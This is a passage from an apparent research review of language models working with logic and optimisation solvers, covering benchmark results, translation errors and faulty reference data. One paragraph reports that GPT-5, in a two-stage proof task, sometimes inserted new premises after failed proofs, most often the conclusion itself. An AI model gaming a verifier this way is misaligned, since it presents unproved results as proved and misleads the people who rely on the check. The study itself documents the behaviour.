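Two of their other results suggest that the choice gets harder when a problem contains fewer clues to its type or shares a prompt with unrelated problems. On puzzles about putting objects in order, the system did slightly worse with three objects than with seven, because the shorter descriptions contained fewer clues. They also put three unrelated problems into one prompt and counted a success only if all three answers were right. The system scored 54.4%, compared with 38.2% for the best alternative. But if it had handled each problem as well as it did separately, it would have got all three right about 78% of the time (0.921³).

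*Adaptive Selection of Symbolic Languages for Improving LLM Logical Reasoning* (2025) describes a similar system that chooses between first-order logic, logic programming and SAT. Its prompt compares the three languages, giving the features of each and the kinds of problem it suits best. This gives the model more information than a bare list of solvers, but a person still has to write the comparison and decide which languages to include.

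### The same logic in different notation

In theory, the choice of formal language should hardly matter, because a program can convert many problems into a single solver's format. *Making LLMs Reason?* (Beiser and Penz, 2025) concludes from this that designers can pick whichever language is easiest for the model. Beiser and Penz think, for instance, that a model will handle "Rains → WetStreet" better than "p1 → p2", although a solver treats the two identically.

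The experiments compared ASP with the language of Pyke, a rule-based solver, and also varied how much explanation the prompt gave. Accuracy differed by up to 53.2 points between set-ups, but that is an extreme case and reflects both the language and the prompt.

*Intermediate Languages Matter* (Beiser, Penz and Musliu, 2025) makes a broader comparison, testing seven models with the same eight prompt styles for every language. On PrOntoQA and ProofWriter, two sets of simple deduction questions, average accuracy was 45.8% with Pyke, 53.9% with ASP, and 60.4% and 65.3% with two notations for first-order logic. Both notations go to the same prover, Prover9, so the solver cannot explain the five-point difference between them. Models wrote valid formulas more often in the more familiar notation, which uses symbols like ∀ and →. However, the five-point difference is not much larger than the uncertainty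 in the averages.

The ranking also changed with the model. Llama-8B averaged 6.8% with ASP and 54.9% with one of the first-order notations, while DeepSeek-R1 did best with ASP, at 88.8%. Many of the differences were too small to be sure of. Beiser and colleagues suspect that the amount of each language in a model's training data explains much of the variation, and Ishay and Lee explain SMT's lead on the grids the same way.

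ASP has two kinds of negation, which make exceptions easier to express but can also make programs harder for a model to write. A minus sign means that something is false, and "not" means that the solver cannot derive it. In one typical error, models mixed them up and wrote expressions like "-not p1(wren)", which the solver rejects.

Beiser and colleagues left ASP and Pyke out of their tests on FOLIO because they judged its first-order statements "effectively impossible to encode in standard logic programming". Ishay and Lee did not include FOLIO among their benchmarks, so their average doesn't cover this kind of problem. ASP is therefore a strong candidate for a single language for puzzles, planning and reasoning with exceptions, but not for logic in general.

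### How much the designers still supply

The strongest evidence for a general system comes from Ishay and Lee's tests without the reference guide. Across the grids, sudokus and planning problems, the models averaged 40.5% alone, 61.4% with ASP but no guide, and 73.1% with both, so nearly two-thirds of the gain came without the guide. On the questions about exceptions in MultiLogicNMR, ASP did slightly better without the guide than with it.

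In planning, by contrast, ASP without the guide scored 11 points below the models alone, and ASP with the guide scored 8 points above them. The guide contains a complete worked program for stacking blocks, the problem that the planning benchmark presents in disguised wording. Ishay and Lee wrote no examples for individual benchmarks, and the program comes from the solver's general manual, but for planning it worked much like a task-specific example. The positive result is therefore weak evidence that the system could handle planning problems that the guide does not cover.

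The length of the guide also mattered. A 22,000-token version, which Gemini 2.5 Pro condensed from the manual, gave an average of 70.0% on the same four benchmarks, while a version about an eighth as long gave the 73.1%. Too much detail about a language can make a model more likely to miss parts of the problem. On the large grids, the reasoning models left out constraints in 66 cases with the long guide, 46 with no guide and 32 with the short one.

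Feedback can replace some of the handwritten prompts. An earlier SMT method by Hao and colleagues used up to ten of them for each domain. When Ishay and Lee ran it without those prompts, it solved 34.6% of the hard ZebraLogic puzzles, far fewer than the models solved alone. Ishay and Lee's own SMT version also had no handwritten prompts, but it could revise its programs in response to feedback, and it solved 84.0%.

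Designers still decide which languages and kinds of question a system can handle. The engine used by Callewaert and colleagues treats every list of objects as complete, which is a problem for benchmarks where "unknown" can be the right answer. They added an extra "unknown" object to each list, which worked in their tests, although they admit it is not theoretically correct. They also chose, for each benchmark, whether a small or a large model should extract the details of the question. Xu and colleagues wrote separate formalisation prompts for each solver and also trained small models on examples from the same benchmarks.

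For capable reasoning models, the gain on constraint puzzles therefore no longer depends on task-specific prompts. The range of problems these systems can handle depends much more on their designers' choices, such as using a language that suits exceptions, writing a menu of problem types that matches the benchmarks, or including a planning example in the guide. None of the three systems was tested on a problem class its designers had not planned for, and Xu and colleagues list mathematics, probability and reasoning about time among the areas their system does not cover.

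## First-order logic

A logic-grid puzzle lists every house and every drink, so a solver can in principle try each arrangement. First-order logic comes with no such list. A formula names objects (Ann, Seattle), gives them properties such as Member(*x*) and relations such as Reads(*x*, *y*), and joins these with "and", "or", "not" and "if". It can also use ∀ ("for all") and ∃ ("there exists"), which cover objects that the text never mentions. "Every student has a tutor" becomes:

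∀*x* (Student(*x*) → ∃*y* Tutor(*y*, *x*))

Most of the evidence comes from FOLIO, a set of problems that experts wrote in fairly natural English. Each problem has about five premises and a conclusion, which the model must label true, false or uncertain.

### How a solver chooses a label

Ni, Xiao and Liang (2026), in *Agentified Assessment of Logical Reasoning Agents*, set out the usual procedure, which looks for a contradiction twice:

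1. Add the denial of the conclusion to the premises. If they cannot all hold together, the label is "true".
2. Otherwise, add the conclusion itself to the premises. If they cannot all hold together, the label is "false".
3. If neither test finds a contradiction, the label is "uncertain".

The premises also have to be consistent with each other. If they aren't, the first test always finds a contradiction, so the solver labels every conclusion "true".

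Semi-decidability matters for the third label, "uncertain", because a prover may search forever when there is no contradiction to find. Suppose the premises are that every person has a parent who is a person and that Ann is a person, and the conclusion to test is that Ann is a teacher. A prover that keeps combining statements can derive that Ann has a parent, that this parent has a parent, and so on without end. A program that looks for small counterexamples would settle this case quickly, but no program settles every case. Researchers therefore set a time limit (60 seconds for Ni and colleagues), and a system that answers "uncertain" when the prover finds nothing in that time will mislabel any conclusion whose proof takes longer.

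This limit hardly affects FOLIO. In *TANSAR* (2026), a study of editable memory for AI systems, a program checked FOLIO's own formulas using only the objects named in each problem plus one unnamed object. This restriction turns each question into a finite SAT problem, so the search always ends. The result matched FOLIO's label on 187 of the 199 examples whose formulas the program could read.

### "Only members may vote"

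Translation causes far more trouble. "Only members may vote" means that anyone who may vote is a member. A model can easily write the implication backwards, so that every member may vote. If the other premise is "Ann is a member" and the conclusion is "Ann may vote", the two versions give different labels:

| Formula | Can Ann be a member who may not vote? | Can Ann be a member who may vote? | Label |
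|---|---|---|---|
| MayVote(*x*) → Member(*x*) | Yes | Yes | Uncertain |
| Member(*x*) → MayVote(*x*) | No | Yes | True |

Both formulas are syntactically valid, so the solver reports no error. The same mistake can also make the solver miss a conclusion that does follow. If Bob is not a member, the correct formula makes "Bob may vote" false, but the reversed one leaves it uncertain.

Even reference answers contain this mistake. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from MALLS, a collection of about 28,000 English sentences with formulas written by GPT-4. The English sentence means that a vacation is relaxing if it includes beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities, but the formula means that a vacation includes them if it is relaxing.

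A model can also translate the sentence structure correctly but get a word wrong. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* describes a FOLIO problem whose conclusion was about "a design by Max". DeepSeek-R1 turned this into a design that Max adores and proved the conclusion true, although the correct label was false. A second language model checking the translation missed the change.

The same study found a cruder failure when it split the work into two stages, with the model first setting the premises and then trying to prove the conclusion in Lean. GPT-5 sometimes added new premises in the second stage, usually after a proof had failed. In 59 of the 105 cases examined, the new premise was the conclusion itself. Comparing the premises in the two stages reveals these additions, but not a premise that was wrong from the start. GPT-5 rarely did anything like this when it wrote the premises and the proof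 together, and 85.3% of its FOLIO answers that compiled were correct.

### From LINC to the Z3 agent

*LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) had a language model translate each problem into first-order logic ten times. It discarded translations with syntax errors, used Prover9 to label the rest, and took a majority vote. On FOLIO, the gain over the best method without a prover was smaller for stronger models. StarCoder+, a small open model, gained 14.2 points and GPT-3.5 gained 7.7. GPT-4 scored 72.5% with the prover and 75.3% with step-by-step reasoning in prose, a difference that could be due to chance.

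On ProofWriter, however, GPT-4 scored 98.3% with the prover, 26 points higher than without it. ProofWriter's sentences are short and machine-generated, and each question has many more premises. GPT-3.5 was almost perfect at every proof depth up to five when it used the prover, but fell to the level of guessing without it once a proof needed more than one step.

On FOLIO, GPT-4's translations often lost information that a human reader would supply. In one problem, the premises were that a person who reads a book gains knowledge and that Harry read *Walden*. GPT-4 did not add that Harry is a person, so Prover9 could not prove that he gained knowledge. In another, GPT-4 turned "Nazi German politician" into a single property, so it no longer followed that the man was German. Another 13% of GPT-4's translations had syntax errors. *NL2LOGIC* (2026) aims to prevent these by having the model describe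 the structure of a formula while an ordinary program writes the code. That leaves errors of meaning, which *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) identifies as the main limit once the code runs.

The best recent result for a solver on FOLIO comes from Ni and colleagues, who reported in March 2026 that Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 86.70% when it wrote Python code for Z3 and 73.89% when it reasoned step by step in prose. The table gives the number of correct answers for each label.

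| Correct label | Questions | Prose | With Z3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 73 | 65 | 66 |
| False | 61 | 27 | 47 |
| Uncertain | 69 | 58 | 63 |
| All | 203 | 150 | 176 |

Of the 26 extra correct answers, 20 were on false conclusions. Ni and colleagues do not report the model's original answers to these, but most were probably "uncertain". Other models often stop reasoning before they reach a contradiction, and a solver doesn't.

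The comparison slightly favours the solver, since the model had up to three attempts to repair code that crashed but only one attempt at reasoning in prose. The repairs to the dataset probably matter less. Ni and colleagues ran the prover Vampire on FOLIO's formulas and had two language-model agents correct formulas that gave the wrong label. Gemini saw only the English text, so better formulas could not help it in either condition. Only corrected labels could change the scores, and Ni and colleagues report potential label errors in 1.5% of these questions. Their automatic process also left 39 of the 203 questions for manual review.

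### Newer models, with and without a prover

*Prove What You Can* (Canoğlu and Qara, November 2026) reported a broader comparison with five models: DeepSeek V4 Flash, GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Grok 4.3 and Qwen 3.5 Flash. ProverQA's problems need six to nine steps of reasoning; a language model wrote the English, and a prover checked the labels. The average scores are given below.

| Dataset | Prose | Translation to Prover9 | Combined method |
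|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | 80.9% | 77.5% | 88.4% |
| ProverQA, hard | 65.0% | 71.5% | 78.8% |
| ProofWriter | 87.0% | 97.2% | 96.8% |
| PrOntoQA | 99.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Translating the whole problem for a prover lowered accuracy on FOLIO by 3.4 points but raised it by 6.5 on ProverQA and 10.2 on ProofWriter. Four of the five models lost accuracy on FOLIO, and the fifth, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, gained only 1.1 points. The gain of almost 13 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash therefore looks unusual, and that model's low score when reasoning in prose may partly explain it.

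When the translation failed on FOLIO, the result was usually "uncertain". The prover system gave the right label to 96% of the uncertain conclusions but to only 71% of the true ones and 62% of the false ones. One missing fact, like the one about Harry, is enough to break a proof. Errors that create a false proof, like the one about voting, are less common, and when the system answered "false", it was right 99% of the time.

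The models made a similar mistake without a prover. Canoğlu and Qara had them list their reasoning steps before giving a label. Across FOLIO, ProverQA and ProofWriter, the models labelled 31% of the false conclusions "uncertain" but fewer than 3% "true".

The combined method uses this pattern. The model first writes its steps and a label, and Prover9 checks each step as a separate problem. If the model answered "true" or "false", that answer stands. If it answered "uncertain", the prover tries to prove the conclusion or its negation from the premises and the steps that passed. On FOLIO, the prover changed only 6.9% of the answers, but about nine in ten of those changes were right, which raised accuracy from 82.4% to 88.4%. The solver helped here by rechecking the model's "uncertain" answers, although giving it the whole problem made the results worse.

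The prover's corrections can also be wrong. Across all four datasets, 41 of the 52 incorrect changes came from translations with contradictory premises, from which a prover can prove anything. An early check that the premises are consistent would catch many of these errors.

None of the five models is among the strongest available in late 2026. The best score on FOLIO without a prover was 85.2%, reached by both Grok 4.3 reasoning in prose and Qwen 3.5 Flash giving only a label. Frontier models would probably score higher, which would leave even less room for a solver to improve accuracy on problems this short.

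A model working alone may still fail on longer or more complex problems. In *Logical Phase Transitions*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored problems by their number of reasoning steps and logical operators, such as "not" and "every". As the score rose, accuracy stayed fairly stable and then fell abruptly, in some cases to the level of guessing. Qwen2.5-7B solved 75.5% of the simplest group in prose and 39.4% of the most complex. The models were from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may fail only at higher complexity. But the pattern resembles the one on logic grids, where the model alone did well until the puzzle reached a certain size.

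### Swapping the nouns

An implausible premise doesn't affect a prover, but it might lead a language model to answer from memory instead of from the text. *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* (Bansal, Kurniawan and Frermann, 2025) tested this on 81 FOLIO problems in which an earlier team had replaced key nouns with implausible ones. The logic stayed the same, as it would if "all dogs are mammals" became "all dogs are reptiles" throughout a problem.

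| Model | Prose, original | Prose, altered | LINC, original | LINC, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 0.3 7B | 87.7% | 61.7% | 60.5% | 56.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% | 72.8% | 60.5% | 55.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.7% | 86.4% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 92.6% | 90.1% | 69.1% | 66.7% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 88.9% | 90.1% | 70.4% | 74.1% |

Altering the problems changed accuracy with LINC by less than five points for every model. When the models reasoned in prose, Mistral 0.3 7B lost about 26 points and Llama 3.1 8B just under 20. But even those two did better on the altered problems in prose than with LINC, so the prover's stability was no reason to prefer it.

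The gap narrowed when the model explained each premise before translating it. On FOLIO's full validation set, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's score with the prover from 58.3% to 68.1%, close to the 70.6% it scored when reasoning in prose. It helped all five models, but each still scored lower with the prover than in prose. These are small open models, whose translations are presumably worse than those of the models Canoğlu and Qara tested.

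### Faults in the benchmark

Many of FOLIO's formulas are wrong. Two reviewers working with Brunello and colleagues checked its validation set by hand, along with 100 examples from MALLS. They found errors in 117 of FOLIO's 275 formula entries (42.5%) and in 42 of the MALLS examples. The share of FOLIO's sentences that are wrong is smaller, because an entry can contain all the premises of a story, about six sentences, and one mistake makes the whole entry wrong. If each faulty entry has one faulty sentence, about 18% of the sentences are wrong.

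The labels are much better than the formulas. Brunello and colleagues corrected 17 of them, or 8.4% of the questions.

These two kinds of error affect different comparisons. Wrong formulas distort tests that compare a model's translation with the reference, because models lose marks for translations that are better than the reference. When the formulas were corrected, accuracy on FOLIO rose from 50.9% to 74.2% for Gemma 4 31B and from 48.4% to 61.5% for GPT-4o-mini.

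Comparisons between a solver and prose depend only on the labels, so most of this doesn't affect them. But 17 wrong labels are enough to reverse a small difference. GPT-4 got about five fewer questions right with LINC, out of 182, after Olausson and colleagues had removed 22 faulty examples. The 26-question lead that Ni and colleagues found is safer. To cancel it, the solver would have to have matched at least 13 of the wrong labels on questions where the prose answer was actually right. Brunello and colleagues did not rerun any comparison of solvers with prose on the corrected labels, so the exact effect is unknown.

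The errors also mean that a perfect reasoner would score only about 92% on the uncorrected labels, so scores in the high 80s are close to the maximum. When Brunello and colleagues gave Z3 the original formulas, its answer differed from the label 18% of the time. This suggests that a solver would do little better with the dataset's own translations than with a current model's. *TANSAR*'s finite check agreed with the labels more often, though apparently on an earlier version of the dataset.

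Some sentences have no single correct formula. "Every student read a book" could mean that all the students read the same book or that each read some book, not necessarily the same one. Brunello and colleagues judged 17.8% of the FOLIO entries and 51% of the MALLS entries ambiguous in this or a similar way.

### Why the gain is smaller than on logic grids

Solvers add less on first-order logic than on logic-grid puzzles, where the solver in *Logic.py* added 66.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B. On FOLIO, recent results range from an average loss of 3.4 points to a gain of 12.8, and Logic-LM's gain of about eight points with GPT-4 falls within that range. The gains on ProofWriter and ProverQA are more consistent, but far smaller than those on logic grids.

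Part of the difference comes from the answer format. A model that guesses among three labels gets about a third of the questions right, so the largest possible gain over guessing is about 67 points. A guess at a whole grid is almost always wrong, which leaves more room for improvement. A failed translation can also be marked correct by accident, because "uncertain" is the right label for about a third of FOLIO.

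The larger part comes from the problems themselves. In the earlier formula, solver gain = *f* − *s*, *f* is the share of questions that models formalise correctly and *s* is the share they solve alone. On FOLIO, *s* is already around 80% because most of the proofs are short, and *f* is no higher because the English leaves so much implicit. The heavy loss on EntailmentBank, whose text is even less explicit, fits this explanation. ProofWriter has explicit rules, which raise *f*, and longer proofs, which lower *s*, so the gain returns.

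### Checking the translation

If translation is the weak point, a system needs to detect formulas that run but are wrong, and researchers first need a good way to measure whether a formula is correct. Many existing metrics score a model's formula by how similar it looks to a reference, which can reward serious mistakes. The FOLIO premise "Holding companies hold several companies" has a reference formula saying that each holding company holds some company. A translation saying that each one holds *every* company scores 0.94 out of 1 on Smatch++, a metric that compares formulas as graphs.

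Suo and Emami (2026) introduced a metric in September 2026 that tests what a formula implies. From the reference, a program derives statements that a correct translation must entail and others that it must not, and Vampire checks each one. Let *P* be the number of required statements, *T* the number of these that the translation entails, and *F* the number of forbidden statements that it entails. Then

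score = 2*T* / (*T* + *P* + *F*)

The faulty translation about holding companies entails both required statements but also two of the four forbidden ones, so it passes four of the six tests and scores 0.67. The failed tests also show the kind of mistake, which here is using "every" instead of "some".

Suo and Emami deliberately damaged FOLIO formulas and found that the severity of the damage explained 80% of the variation in this score, compared with at most 17% for any earlier metric. On 434 real translations graded by experts, the score averaged 0.80 for correct translations and 0.20 for those with major errors. However, the metric needs a correct reference formula, which new problems don't have and FOLIO often lacks.

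*FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, November 2026) checks a model's formula without a reference. It uses a large hand-written grammar of English to work out the possible readings of a sentence, and a fixed program converts each reading into logic. Z3 then looks for a situation in which the formula and a reading disagree. For "Only members may vote", a member who may not vote is consistent with the correct reading but not with the reversed formula, "All members may vote". If at least one reading agrees with the formula in every situation, the system certifies the formula. It rejects a formula only after searching all the readings it can handle, and otherwise it abstains.

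The system's verdicts on formulas written by three small models matched the reference 99.7% to 100% of the time, depending on the dataset. Most of the few disagreements involved ambiguous sentences such as "Some A is not P", which under the grammar can also mean that no A is P. Language models acting as judges did much worse, often because they accepted almost everything.

However, the system often gives no verdict. It abstained on 22% of the correct reference formulas in ProofWriter, but on none of those in the other three datasets. Whole problems go unanswered more often, because one uncertified premise blocks an answer. When Clark and Katz let a rule-based reasoner answer only if every formula had a certificate, it answered 25.5% of the questions in ProofWriter, 70.2% in RuleTaker (a similar set of rule-based problems) and 56.7% in PrOntoQA, all correctly.

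Clark and Katz also tried falling back on unchecked formulas where no certified ones existed, for users who would rather have an answer than a guarantee. On ProofWriter, this method answered 79.0% of all questions correctly, but 12% of the answers it gave were wrong.

Clark and Katz did not test the system on FOLIO, which has harder English. The system covers only a limited range of sentence types and needs a separate set of conversion rules for each domain, which they developed with help from a language model. Long sentences are also a problem because they can have thousands of possible analyses.

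## Optimisation

The solver added little in first-order logic because the proofs were short and much of the information was implicit in the English. Optimisation problems look more like logic grids, because their numbers and constraints are usually explicit and the search can be enormous. Unlike logic grids, though, they require the best answer, not just one that fits the constraints.

### What an objective adds

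An optimisation model has variables, constraints and an objective. Suppose a factory makes *x* tonnes of one product, earning 3 per tonne, and *y* tonnes of another, earning 2 per tonne. It can make 4 tonnes in total, and at most 2 tonnes of the first product:

maximise 3*x* + 2*y*
subject to *x* + *y* ≤ 4
*x* ≤ 2
*x* ≥ 0, *y* ≥ 0

The best plan is *x* = 2 and *y* = 2, which earns 10. A solver also proves that no plan earns more, in this case because 3*x* + 2*y* equals 2(*x* + *y*) + *x*, which is at most 2 × 4 + 2 = 10.

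If the language model leaves out "*x* ≤ 2", the solver returns *x* = 4 and *y* = 0, reports an optimum of 12, and gives no error. Its proof is valid for the problem it received, since 3*x* + 2*y* is never more than 3(*x* + *y*), which is at most 12. Dropping a constraint can never make the reported optimum worse, so a surprisingly good result may come from an undetected translation error.

Other omissions don't change the answer. Without "*y* ≥ 0" it is still 10, because the proof never used that constraint, so a test that checks only the final number would pass the faulty model. But if the factory's total capacity fell to 1 tonne, that model would give *x* = 2 and *y* = −1, with earnings of 4, when the true maximum is 3.

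The factory problem is a linear programme, which means its objective and constraints use only sums of variables multiplied by fixed numbers, and the variables can be fractions. In a mixed-integer programme, some variables must be whole numbers, which usually makes it much harder to solve.

*Learning to Model Optimization Problems from Solver Outcomes* (Guan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how a language model turns a word problem into solver code. A golf course must transport at least 80 guests with as few carts as possible. A golf cart carries four guests and a pull cart carries one, and at most 60% of the carts can be golf carts. The language model first writes the problem as algebra. With *x* golf carts and *y* pull carts, the aim is to minimise *x* + *y* subject to 4*x* + *y* ≥ 80 and *x* ≤ 0.6(*x* + *y*). The model then writes Python code that declares each variable,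 adds each constraint, sets the objective and calls Gurobi, a commercial solver, which returns 29. The problem text does not state that the numbers of carts must be whole, and if the model does not declare the variables as integers, the solver returns 28.57.

### From NL4Opt to ORLM

Much of the early work grew out of NL4Opt, a competition at the NeurIPS conference in 2022. Its dataset had 1,101 linear programming word problems, according to *Not All Problems Are Best Modeled as MILP* (2026). The problems came from six domains, such as advertising and transport, and the organisers kept three out of the training data to test whether systems could handle unfamiliar subjects.

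OptiMUS (AhmadiTeshnizi, Gao and Udell, 2024) prompts a large model to write a formulation, run it and correct it over several steps. ORLM (Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead trains smaller open models on generated problems with worked solutions. In Guan and colleagues' comparison, GPT-4o scored 70.3% on NL4Opt with a standard prompt and 82.0% inside OptiMUS, while a 7-billion-parameter model with ORLM's training scored 84.9%. On IndustryOR, a set of 100 problems that *Solver-Informed RL* (2025) describes as real cases from various industries, GPT-4o scored 27% with a standard prompt and 34% inside OptiMUS, and the ORLM-trained model scored 27%.

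These scores are slightly generous because Guan and colleagues accepted any value within 5% of the right one. In the golf-course problem, for example, they would have accepted a total of 28.57 carts.

### Text, code or solver

*OPT-Engine* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measures the solver gain directly, using a generator for ten families of problem. Five are linear programmes, such as planning production or dividing money among investments, and five are mixed-integer problems, such as packing a knapsack or finding the shortest tour of a set of cities. The generator can make any of these problems larger, for instance by adding cities, and uses a solver to find the right answer.

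The models reasoned in text, reasoned with Python but no optimisation solver, or wrote a formulation for a solver. The table shows DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy on three families of mixed-integer problems, where an answer counted as correct if it was within 0.1% of the optimum.

| Problem | Size | Text | Python, no solver | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest tour | Easy | 58.3% | 85.0% | 91.7% |
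| Shortest tour | Hard | 2.0% | 44.0% | 80.0% |
| Knapsack | Easy | 89.2% | 87.7% | 92.3% |
| Knapsack | Hard | 45.6% | 78.6% | 95.7% |
| Cheapest network flow | Easy | 10.0% | 90.0% | 100.0% |
| Cheapest network flow | Hard | 0.0% | 75.0% | 100.0% |

As on logic grids, the gain grew with problem size, from 33 to 78 points on tours and from 3 to 50 on knapsacks. Python without a solver accounted for more than half of the gain on all three hard sets, which supports the view that much of the benefit comes from running code. The solver added another 17 to 36 points.

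Chen and colleagues also recorded whether each answer obeyed the constraints. On the hardest tours, 64% of the text answers did, but only 2% were optimal, and the average excess length was about 12%. The model listed every possible tour when there were few cities. As the number grew, it switched to shortcuts such as always visiting the nearest remaining city, and it wrote less as the problem became harder. A tour 12% too long may be good enough for a delivery driver, but the model has no way to check whether the excess is 12% or 50%.

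Qwen3-4B, a small model, was an exception. On the smallest problems, it did better working in text than using the solver, because many of its solver programs failed to run. Chen and colleagues report the share that ran for three problem families, where it was only 23% to 36%. After reinforcement learning, the model did better with the solver at every problem size.

Chen and colleagues then changed the problems to see what caused errors. Making the wording harder or adding a constant to the objective made little difference. But one or two extra constraints, such as a missing road between two cities, lowered accuracy substantially, whether the models answered in text or used a solver. The researchers suggest that models rely on textbook versions of famous problems. Their test of changed objectives was weak, though, because adding a constant doesn't change which plan is best.

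### Rules and preferences

Less familiar objectives cause trouble. Many practical problems combine rules that a plan must obey with preferences it should satisfy if possible. MaxSAT, an extension of SAT, handles both by giving each preference a weight and minimising the total weight of the preferences a plan breaks.

*Reliable Reasoning with Large Language Models via Preference-Based Maximum Satisfiability* (Orvalho, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2026) tested language models with a MaxSAT solver on 75 problems, each posed once without preferences and three times with different sets of preferences. On scheduling, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro found no optimal schedules when they answered directly, 9% and 14% when they wrote ordinary Python, and 56% and 59% when they planned and then wrote an encoding for the solver. On set cover, where the task is to choose sets that together contain every required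 item, the solver raised their scores from 29% and 34% to 82% and 87%. Part of the gain over direct answers may come from retries, since the solver system could revise its code after an error.

The preferences were hard to encode. GPT-5.5 scored 92% on scheduling both without preferences and with one of the three preference sets, but only 20% with each of the other two. The solver guarantees the best plan only for the weights and penalties it receives.

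One of the study's examples shows how an error in an objective can escape notice. Six jobs must go into eight time slots. Some jobs must come before others, and each has a preferred deadline. Answering directly, GPT-5.5 put job 1 before job 2, which the rules forbid. With the solver, it produced a legal schedule that missed only one deadline, which no legal schedule could meet. But the task also asked for the earliest of the equally good schedules, and this one leaves the first slot empty, even though every job could move one slot earlier without changing the penalty for missed deadlines. Orvalho and colleagues call the schedule optimal, and their automatic check covers only the rules and the penalty.

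### From textbook to industrial problems

The problems so far are small, and most are variations on standard exercises. In *Constructing Industrial-Scale Optimization Modeling Benchmark*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2026) built MIPLIB-NL from MIPLIB 2017, a collection of mostly real mixed-integer programmes that researchers use to test solvers. The MIPLIB 2017 files contain equations without explanation. For 223 of the files, experts worked out what the equations meant and described the problem in ordinary language, with the data in separate files.

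Industrial problems contain whole families of constraints. "No warehouse may ship more than its capacity in any month" gives 2,400 constraints for 200 warehouses over a year, but the model can write them all as one loop. The length of the formalisation therefore hardly grows with the number of warehouses, which should favour a solver. Accuracy still fell sharply:

| System | NL4Opt | IndustryOR | MIPLIB-NL |
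|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 81.8% | 73.8% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 79.0% | 52.4% | 36.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 78.0% | 76.2% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 77.6% | 64.3% | 23.8% |
| SIRL, 32 billion parameters | 87.9% | 61.9% | 1.4% |
| ORLM, 8 billion parameters | 77.1% | 40.5% | 0.6% |
| Average of all 14 systems | 78.8% | 56.3% | 17.9% |

The average score fell by 61 points between NL4Opt and MIPLIB-NL, partly because models specially trained for optimisation fell further than the rest. The nine general-purpose models fell by about 50 points, from 77% to 27%, while SIRL, which had the best score on NL4Opt, solved almost nothing on MIPLIB-NL. The format may have contributed, because the specialised models had mostly trained on problems with all the numbers in the text. The real difference could also be larger, because several of the older benchmarks contain wrong reference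 answers, which can lower scores.

Size explains only part of the fall. Average accuracy was 20.4% on problems with at least 10,000 variables and constraints, but still only 32.3% on those with fewer than 500. Li and colleagues attribute 48% of the failures to wrong formulations, such as missing capacity limits, 45% to code that didn't run, and 7% to the solver running out of time. These models date from 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

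### When the solver runs out of time

On some problems, the solver itself is too slow. *FrontierOR* (Kong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects 180 tasks from research papers on problems that need a faster method than a general solver. A typical large instance has about 40,000 variables, and the largest have around 100 million. Kong and colleagues gave Gurobi, a general solver, a standard formulation of each instance and one hour on a single processor core. In 52% of the 900 large instances, Gurobi found a valid plan but did not prove it optimal. In these cases, the gap between its plan and its bound on the best possible result was typically about 24%.

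Each of twelve language models then read a description and wrote a program, which could call Gurobi or use another method. To succeed, the program had to return a legal plan at most 1% worse than the reference, in no more time than Gurobi had taken.

| Model | Program ran | Legal plan | Within 1% | Within 1% and as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 99% | 69% | 60% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99% | 58% | 44% | 30% |
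| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 46% | 42% | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93% | 34% | 29% | 22% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81% | 9% | 8% | 4% |

The last column is a harsh standard, because a program that gave Gurobi the reference formulation would take about as long as the reference and could fail for being a second slower. The column before it better shows how often a model interpreted the problem correctly and could find a good plan.

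Weaker models mostly passed the whole problem to the solver. Several stronger ones more often combined methods, for example by using local search, which improves a plan through small changes. Feedback also helped. On the 50 hardest tasks, the best model's first program succeeded in 51% of cases. A system that could test 20 candidate programs per task on one instance raised this to 78% on four other instances. *FrontierOR* shares some authors with that system, but all three systems it compared gained at least 25 percentage points. The first system's revisions still made the results worse on seven tasks.

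Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) draw a similar lesson from MIPLIB-NL in *LLMs as Adaptive Meta-Solvers*. They had DeepSeek-V4-Pro try three approaches: using a solver, writing an exact algorithm for the particular problem, and writing a heuristic (a shortcut that usually finds a good answer). These solved overlapping but different sets of problems. The researchers then trained an open model to choose between the approaches, rewarding a correct answer more if few other correct attempts at that problem had used the same approach. The resulting 32-billion-parameter model outperformed GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

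### Correct models that are slow to solve

A correct formulation can still be slow to solve. Mixed-integer solvers usually start by ignoring the whole-number requirement, which gives an easier problem and an optimistic estimate of the best value. They then split the problem into cases until the estimate matches the value of the best solution found. A formulation that gives poor estimates leads to more splitting.

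Suppose *x* lies between 0 and 6, *z* is 0 or 1, and *x* may not exceed 2 when *z* is 1. The usual way to write this is

*x* ≤ 2 + *M*(1 − *z*)

where *M* is a number large enough to switch the limit off when *z* is 0. Both *M* = 4 and *M* = 8 do this correctly. But when the solver tries *z* = ½, the first limits *x* to 4, while the second allows 6, the most *x* could ever be. The smaller number therefore gives the solver a better estimate.

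In *Right Answers, Costly Models*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote an ordinary and an expert formulation for each of 561 tasks and compared them with formulations by eleven language models. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate, at 91.3%. On the tasks each model solved correctly, its formulations took 1.5 to 2 times as much total solver time as the expert ones, but about half as much as the ordinary ones.

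In the worst cases, two of GPT-5.5's formulations took 236 and 178 times as long to solve as the expert versions. The second, which assigned departments to cities, used 5,472 yes-or-no variables where the expert used 288. However, the number of variables doesn't reliably predict solving time. Of 735 correct formulations that were smaller than the expert's, 61% took longer to solve.

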